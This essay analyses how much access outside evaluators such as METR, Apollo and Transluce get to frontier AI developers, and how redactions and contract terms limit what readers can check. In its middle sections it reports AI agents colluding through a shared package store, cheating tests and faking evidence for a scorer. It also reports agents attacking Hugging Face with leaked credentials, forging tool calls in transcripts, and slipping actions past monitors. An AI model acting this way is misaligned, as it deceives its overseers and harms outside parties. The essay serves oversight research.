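A developer can respond by attesting that it removed nothing, as OpenAI did for the transcripts it showed METR, or by keeping a record of its cuts. An attestation still requires the evaluator to trust the developer. Letting the evaluator draw the sample from the full set is better, because the evaluator then doesn't have to guess what the developer would have done.

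### Delay and the model access gap

Screening takes time, during which the developer's staff may be using the model. On 14 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). By April, the company's internal use of autonomous agents had already outgrown its traditional access controls and monitoring. One of the models that broke into real systems was an internal research model, so delay can be harmful well before a launch.

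Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026) introduces the term "model access gap" for the difference between the models a developer's employees can use and those available to outside safety researchers and evaluators. Nardo gives five possible causes, starting with the most serious. Developers may never release their best models, or may release them late. Safeguards may restrict only outsiders. Outsiders may also be unable to pay for enough use or to fine-tune the models for their own work.

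Nardo expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. How much this lag matters depends on how quickly AI improves. If U(T) is the factor by which the best internal model at time T speeds up someone's work, and δ is the lag, insiders have an advantage of U(T)/U(T − δ) over outsiders. For a fixed lag, this advantage stays constant if U grows exponentially and increases if U grows faster than that.

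Nardo illustrates this with figures for software research from a forecast by the AI Futures group. In June 2028, insiders would work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and outsiders three months behind would work perhaps twice as fast. By February 2029, insiders would work 84 times as fast and outsiders 9 times. Nardo thinks this overstates the gap, because outsiders will mostly do work that benefits less from AI than software research does. The forecast is also highly uncertain.

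The access gap is a serious objection to slow release, but it applies less directly to screening safety records. Nardo expects the lag to grow mainly because governments will be more involved in release decisions, and partly because models will need more vetting and safeguards. A developer that showed evaluators its raw transcripts would barely reduce that lag. Nardo is also mostly concerned with researchers who want to use the best models to speed up their own work. A commenter on the post points out that people who study the models need different things, such as fine-tuning and access to the model's internals, and considers this access comparably important.

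Nardo predicted that safeguards would contribute little to the gap. Several people disagreed, saying from experience that safeguards were already hindering safety research. One wrote that cyber safeguards had recently been "a huge issue" for their research on controlling AI systems, and another that Apollo Research couldn't use Claude Fable without its strict filters on AI research.

Developers can reply that rushing also causes problems, as happened in the Irregular accidents. Spending a week checking the test environment would have been well worth it. But the response to the accidents also shows how external testing can fall behind internal testing. Anthropic paused its internal cyber evaluations only briefly and the external ones apparently for longer, although it had found misconfigurations in both kinds of environment.

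### What the critics ask for

None of these critics asks for a copy of the weights. Freedman and Hadfield want licensed organisations outside the companies to judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Nardo wants outsiders to be able to use the best internal models, ideally without a markup. The weights could stay on the developer's servers. The two letters from Congress concern containment, detection and disclosure.

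Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, comes closest to demanding full outside access. He wants OpenAI to keep the pledge its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Even employee-level access need not include the weights. Anthropic, for example, has been reducing the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain them.

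These critics want to inspect models and records that remain under the developer's security, so the warning that stolen weights can't be recalled doesn't address their argument. The relevant risk is that evaluators might leak what they read or lose control of a model they are testing. Developers have good replies on both points, but these support vetting, monitoring and secure premises more than removing evidence.

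OpenAI has since moved some way towards the critics. On 16 November it signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can work inside the company with some of the resources that its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data. Fifteen months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had listed all three among the things to protect from evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of partners but thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI grants access "based on what each evaluation needs", so how much the evaluators see will depend on who decides those needs.

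## What outside investigators were shown and what was withheld

Most detailed public accounts of outside access come from METR. Its *Featured Research* lists six projects with developers between October 2025 and August 2026, and METR published three more reviews in October and November. METR takes no payment for this work, although developers have given it free use of their models. For each project, the main questions are what METR received, who selected it, what the developer cut from the published version, and whether METR could tell readers about the cuts.

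### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first was a pilot about sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, along with other material, so METR could compare the drafts and see what the public version left out.

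Comparing drafts of Anthropic's report shows only what the company cut, and an evaluator who receives only the screened version can't see even that. A dishonest company could also leave damaging evidence out of the first draft. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

Anthropic also shared the unredacted text of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR discussed the redactions planned for the public version and judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. It reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR published its account on 12 March, before readers could see the second version. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match that version, and promised another review if the update contained anything that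 materially affected its opinions.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report omitted evidence rather than redacting it. Its section on automated R&D, the use of AI to do AI research, relied on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used the models. The public couldn't examine this evidence, but the report contained no redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. Readers are less likely to notice and question an omission than a redaction. METR had seen some of the evidence through other projects and tried to indicate where it had influenced the review. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

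In May, METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, and criticised its sample size, question granularity and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation. An evaluator can show that an argument is weak without seeing the missing evidence, but would need that evidence to determine how high the risk is.

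### Four developers in one assessment

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined whether the agents that four developers use internally might act against the companies' wishes. The companies gave METR access to models and extensive non-public information. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a test environment or fabricating results.

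METR wrote private reports as well as the public one. It needed the companies' approval to publish non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control over the public report. The companies could also leave the project without a public announcement.

In a June 2026 progress report to its donors, METR said that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access had let it state a conclusion about risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It also thought that periodic assessments of a whole company were much more promising than the usual assessment of a single model at launch. METR has an interest in saying this, but being able to drop those caveats is a more specific benefit than evaluators usually claim for deeper access.

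The right to leave quietly probably made it easier for companies to join, but it also means readers can't tell whether any company joined and then left. If a fifth developer had withdrawn because METR had found something alarming, the published report would still have covered four developers.

A monitoring review in July and August 2026 had tighter terms. The evaluators worked under escort and on company devices. They could not disclose redactions, so a reader can't tell whether the developer left the report alone or cut it heavily.

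### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's most detailed investigation was of the attack on Hugging Face, which began with ExploitGym, a set of tests in which a model has to capture a flag by hacking into software through a particular flaw. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tests. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

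ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tests are impossible. Agents given impossible tests looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store.

The agents worked out within hours how to generate the right flags. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and to fake the evidence it would read.

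On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them for the others. The agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other ExploitGym runs. By the following afternoon, they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, although they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

### Two days that became six

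On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms of an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research arrived that evening for a two-day visit. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains.

When the team asked how OpenAI had assembled the data, OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to answer their questions and let them run more experiments. After the team's second report to OpenAI pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them again on 15 and 16 August. This time OpenAI used a simpler search, for any ExploitGym transcript from either model that mentioned the message board. It found 1,196, some of which the team already had.

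METR traced its sample of messages and estimated that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message board activity. Many transcripts had gaps, so the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of what agents had done on the board.

METR says it significantly expanded and revised the report after both return visits. The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, referred to a stage of some large project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually for one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report might have mistaken one of the main organisers for a stage of the project.

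OpenAI raised the investigators' limit on GPT-5.6 Sol from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and METR estimates that they used about $400,000 in free credits. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

### What OpenAI kept out of scope

The day before the agreement, METR had published what it wanted from such investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data to trace the causes of misbehaviour.

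The agreement with OpenAI was narrower and covered seven questions. Six closely resembled METR's, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so its own researchers couldn't query it either.

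OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. METR's transcripts supported the end date, but the agreement did not allow METR to check the start date. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

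The end date also weakened the evidence about the days METR did examine. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By the 19th, agents had gained administrator permissions that probably made it fairly easy to edit or delete old messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so, but it had no transcripts from those later days and couldn't rule it out.

The agents had also tampered with some of the transcripts. In at least 96 of them, METR found faked tool calls, where the transcript shows one command but the agent ran another. All the examples it found were obvious, small-scale tests of the technique, though subtler ones would have been harder to detect. A transcript can therefore be misleading even if the developer truthfully says it removed nothing.

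### What readers of the report could check

METR states in its public report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text says so. The report notes cuts to details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model, how long the transcripts were, and how often the agents' computing environments reset. METR considered the details about resets immaterial to understanding the incident. The details about the model's training and use may matter more to readers who wonder whether OpenAI's other models could behave the same way.

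METR also disclosed that it knew the investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgment calls about drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

The team also had far more text than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied. Even if OpenAI had shared every transcript it had, the team would have needed more time or more reliable tools to make good use of them.

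The New York Times criticised the arrangement in an article that The Indian Express published as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The article said OpenAI had dictated the terms, restricted the investigation to the week of the attack and let the researchers in for only a few days. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole two-month episode, but in less depth. METR had not seen that report before publication and could not vouch for it. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers into its offices.

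The official period was 18 days rather than a week, but almost all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later, so the criticism is fair in substance. METR was much more positive, praising OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming and calling the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI supplied considerably more than it had first offered, but only on the questions and dates it had agreed to.

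### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR had been his job. He believed he was really fired for repeatedly warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

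Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

In a 9 October note reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, as well as a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the three researchers were fired for raising safety concerns, and said the company remained committed to embedding outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety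 Researchers*, had reported from unnamed sources that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't determine which account is right. Its note does not accuse METR of leaking anything. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the two signed a new agreement in November. Even so, employees who brief evaluators now have a reason to say less unless they know exactly what they may share. This could affect future investigations, since METR relied on conversations with staff to learn how OpenAI had assembled its data.

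### Anthropic's investigation and reviews in the autumn

On 9 September, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR covering its own hacking incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the agreement allows employees to share confidential information with METR, which will also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can therefore look for a wider pattern, which OpenAI had kept out of scope. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it.

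If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. METR published two reviews about Anthropic that week, but The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that they were separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. None of that investigation's findings appear to have become public by mid-November, so it isn't yet clear how much the broader terms helped.

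Anthropic's August 2026 risk report led to two quite different reviews. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the internal version of the report and described itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after feedback from the company and kept its conclusions. The lack of redactions is only mildly reassuring, because the reviewers had seen none of the underlying evidence.

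Anthropic gave METR much more access for a study of how fast AI research is accelerating. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR received data on training and computing power, saw benchmark results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR called this access to internal data unprecedented, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

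METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On benchmarks alone, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its documentation for a released model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it shows how public data can lag behind what a developer knows.

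In the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its broadest conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted withheld.

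Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

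That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but the redactions severely limited what readers could check. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. For example, METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. A reader who doubts that figure can't work through the evidence as METR did. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the report did not make its evidence transparent.

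METR also reviewed the section on automated R&D in the August risk report, with access to the private version. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than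 "less than two".

An evaluator who saw only the public version would not have known that Anthropic was less certain in private. A list of redacted passages might not have revealed this either, because the difference was in the wording. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's review, but it left this comparison in.

### The cases compared

| Project | What METR received | Who chose the material | What the public did not see | What METR could disclose | Effect on the conclusions |
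|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions | Anthropic | Redacted passages | That it had seen both versions | METR could compare the drafts, but not detect evidence missing from both |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Two versions of the report, unredacted | Anthropic | Redacted passages and, at first, the later version | Its comments on the redactions | Readers had to wait for the text that METR had judged |
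| February risk report, reviewed in May 2026 | The report, and some internal evidence from other projects | Anthropic | Internal test, monitoring and survey data | That the report relied on non-public evidence | METR found the argument inadequate |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | The four developers | Evidence the companies did not approve | Its own conclusions, but not a company's departure | METR needed fewer caveats, but readers can't tell whether a company left |
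| Hugging Face, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | OpenAI, which added data after METR's questions | Most raw chains of thought, and details of the research model | That OpenAI had made redactions, and whether they mattered | Good evidence of what the agents did, little on how training led to it |
| August risk report on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report only | Anthropic | The internal version of the report | That Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions | A light review without the underlying evidence |
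| AI research speed and the related risk section, November 2026 | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report | Anthropic | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | That redactions existed, and which findings depended on them | Readers have to trust METR's interpretation |

In all seven projects, METR saw more than the public did. Many of the publicly known cuts came after METR had inspected the material, so they belonged to publication review rather than screening. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can let an evaluator read unredacted records and still keep secrets out of the published report. But the table can't include evidence that a developer never mentioned to METR, and METR did not receive a copy of the weights in any of these projects.

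The developers also decided whether to invite METR. A company that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to, so these projects may have gone better than randomly selected ones would have. Five of the seven involved Anthropic alone, and a single evaluator led them all, so they can't show how a reluctant developer or a less experienced evaluator would behave.

Seven projects are also too few to show much about how often access leads to a leak. Even if none of them led to one, which outsiders can't confirm, the risk could still be as high as about 35% per project, at the usual 95% confidence level and assuming every project carried the same independent risk. Nobody would knowingly accept that risk for the most dangerous material, and lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 projects without a leak.

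## The terms of trusted access

METR's terms differed from one project to the next, which is one reason its findings are hard to compare. In September 2026, two chief executives appeared to promise simpler terms. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for embedded evaluators as a first step toward pacing AI development, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier developers had committed to giving evaluators this kind of access to how they train, test and use models. Apollo welcomed the commitment but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings hardly influenced decisions.

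A day earlier, Apollo Research had made its own case for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the causes arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do damage inside the company long before launch, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use a model.

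The Hugging Face example supports the demand for early access particularly well. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, so no pre-launch test would have included it. The example is weaker support for access equal to an employee's, because METR's team reconstructed most of the attack from transcripts that OpenAI had selected.

Employee-level access is also an imprecise standard, because employees of the same company can open different files and few are allowed to publish what they read. A developer and an evaluator therefore still need a contract, and OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are the best-documented examples.

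### Four pilots at OpenAI

The four evaluators that signed with OpenAI in November have different tasks. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for studying how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of each project at length, and Apollo and Transluce published their own accounts.

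| Evaluator | What it examines | What OpenAI agreed to provide | What the public should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, conversations with researchers | Two reports, which OpenAI can redact |
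| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Findings from the assessment |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | One report on released models, which OpenAI can redact |
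| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Work alongside OpenAI's researchers, using Goodfire's own platform | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's project may well make the models safer, but a reader who wants an independent judgment of OpenAI will probably get more from the other three projects.

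### Who may come in

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot begins. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The screening mainly reduces the risk that someone steals secrets or takes them to a competitor. Reuters found that AI companies worry about this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

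Approval also gives the developer a veto, which it could use to keep out the people most likely to find a problem. Agreeing on the permitted reasons for refusal in advance makes this harder. But "conflict of interest" is a flexible term, and in a field of a few dozen organisations, the most experienced evaluators have usually worked with several developers. If every developer refused people who had recently worked at a competitor, each would have to use less experienced ones.

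Developers vet some customers as well as evaluators. Vetted customers get less restricted models for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own software. A customer may pass the same checks and use the same model as an evaluator, but the customer wants to get a job done and usually has no need to see the developer's test records or tell the public how the model behaved. Admitting hundreds of vetted customers may teach a developer a lot about what its model is good for, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone outside has checked the developer's safety claims. The leak risks also differ, because customers may far outnumber evaluators and keep their access for as long as they pay.

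### What they may examine

Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Within those limits, OpenAI agreed to provide relevant code and datasets and let Apollo query intermediate checkpoints. Apollo will also get results from reinforcement learning, including available reasoning traces and the rewards the model received. The rewards matter because Apollo wants to know whether training encouraged models to deceive their developers, and the answers alone don't show which ones were rewarded.

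OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or reveal intellectual property, but it has promised not to do so just because the information might be unfavourable. A narrow scope reduces how much can leak, but it probably gives the developer more control than any other term, since evaluators can't draw conclusions from evidence they never receive. The promise about unfavourable information helps, but Apollo would find it hard to prove a breach, because an evaluator who is told that a dataset contains trade secrets can't open it to check whether that is the real reason.

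METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. It can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more, but it has no agreed right to follow a problem into another run. In a footnote that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for an alignment assessment, which would broadly survey misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example.

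If METR can study only one run, the largest is a sensible choice, because problems that appear only at greater scale should show up there first. But METR can't learn from one run how common those problems are across the company. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope.

Time limits also matter. Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks from early December. Those six weeks contain at most 30 business days, and fewer with the holidays, so Transluce may not have much more than the 20 that AEF-1 treats as a common minimum. Six weeks is still much longer than the four days SecureBio had for Astra.

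Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. This suits an investigation in which the evaluators don't yet know what they need. It benefited both OpenAI and METR during the Hugging Face investigation, when METR's questions led to two more visits, though OpenAI could have refused either one.

### Where they work

Transluce's team will work on OpenAI's premises with devices OpenAI supplies, and Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo also has to use OpenAI's equipment. These rules make files harder to copy and reduce the harm if a thief breaks into the evaluator's own network.

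Strict rules about devices don't seem to stop evaluators from finding serious faults. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for the monitoring review of July and August 2026, which had similar rules. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have exploited to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, which was presumably more useful to them than being allowed to take a laptop home.

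But the owner of the devices could read the evaluators' unfinished notes or work out from their searches what they suspected. That would give a dishonest developer time to prepare an explanation or stop cooperating. A written promise not to look, with logs that the evaluators can inspect, would reduce the risk. OpenAI has offered something similar for remote tests. It said in 2025 that it provided "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it didn't store what users sent to its models. Transluce may also run some of its own tools and tests on the models, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's.

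### Whom they may talk to

Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it may suggest names. It must record formal conversations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

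A list of approved people reduces the risk that an engineer who doesn't know the terms will mention an unannounced product or someone else's medical leave. It can also protect the employees on the list. After the dismissals in October, staff at OpenAI have good reason to want written permission before they speak to an outsider.

But the company could approve only people likely to reassure the evaluators. The rule about other employees is more worrying, because an employee with a serious complaint may be the one who least wants management to know about the conversation. That employee might still be able to use a confidential channel outside the pilot, but the evaluators would then be unable to check the complaint while they were in the building. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its own hacking incidents lets employees share confidential information with METR, which suggests a developer can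 be more permissive.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's descriptions of the projects, which mention conversations with researchers for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR. She considered interviews important because employees point out what evaluators have missed. She also objected that none of the evaluators had access to OpenAI's internal Slack.

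Slack messages would be valuable to an evaluator because people write them before they know that an incident will matter. Slack also contains personal matters and business unrelated to safety, so a developer can reasonably refuse to open all of it. The developer could still give access to the channels where staff discuss the models under examination.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It also has a process for evaluators to get official statements about things they have learned informally.

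### Who pays

Payment terms mostly protect an evaluation's readers, because an evaluator who depends on a developer's fees might soften a finding to keep the client. Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered payment to all its outside evaluators, that some declined, and that no payment depended on the result.

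That last rule prevents a developer from buying a particular answer, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. Refusing money doesn't remove this problem, because future access is valuable too. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, but have not settled the details. OpenAI will therefore be deciding what to allow next at about the time Transluce is writing its report.

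Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but Goodfire might still be for sale one day, which gives it reason to stay on good terms with a buyer as large as OpenAI.

A developer that pays for evaluators' computing also controls how much they can use. Few nonprofits could have afforded the roughly $400,000 of model use that OpenAI gave METR's team for the Hugging Face investigation. If OpenAI had offered a tenth of that, it would have restricted the investigation even if it had provided every document the team requested.

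### What they may publish

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators in November 2025. One excerpt defines confidential information to include the terms of the contract, the work the evaluator produces and whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's technology. Another lets evaluators publish research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. It also treats a model's outputs as confidential if OpenAI has not released the model by the date the evaluator wants to publish.

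Under these terms, an evaluator who found a serious fault could not report it without permission, and might also need permission to reveal which term prevented the report. OpenAI did approve detailed reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular. In another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which remain protected for as long as they are secret. Two years is a long time in this field, and most readers would want to know about a dangerous fault while people were still using the model.

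METR tells readers about such restrictions. METR (2026) states at the top of its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. In return, METR received raw chains of thought, updated answers to its questions about risk, and a version of the model without safeguards. For the Frontier Risk Report, the companies' approval covered only the non-public facts that METR wanted to disclose.

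It is better for the evaluator if the company approves only the facts in a report, because the company can then keep a fact secret but has no say over the argument. If it approves the whole report, it can also object to the tone or the conclusion, and its communications staff have the job of protecting its reputation. A note about the approval warns readers, but they still don't know what the evaluator would have written without it.

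The November pilots moved away from approval of the whole text. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives it before publication and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms are similar, and they specify that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence for a conclusion. Readers could therefore learn whether the evaluator found signs of deception without seeing the evidence needed to check that conclusion.

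According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI had still been seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, so this is a considerable change in six weeks.

Transluce accepted a much tighter restriction on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will examine at least one, but it may not publish any results about them. The restriction protects unannounced products and research methods. It also keeps the public from seeing results on the models for which outside evidence is scarcest, because nobody else can test them. If Transluce found that such a model behaved like the Hugging Face attackers, it could tell OpenAI and a committee of its foundation's board, but not the public.

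### Reporting what the developer refused

In the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, without the right to disclose redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future, and the November agreements provide some. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

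The right to report a developer's refusals exposes very little of what the developer keeps secret. A sentence such as "OpenAI declined to show us its training data for this model" rarely helps a competitor, but it lets readers distinguish an evaluator who looked and found nothing from one who couldn't look. The right may have its greatest effect before publication, because a manager who knows that a refusal will appear in the report has to consider whether it will look reasonable.

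Evaluators can only report refusals they know about. If nobody tells Transluce that a test exists, Transluce won't ask for it. The right to report refusals therefore works best with a complete index of the developer's tests and records, even if the evaluators can't open every item on it.

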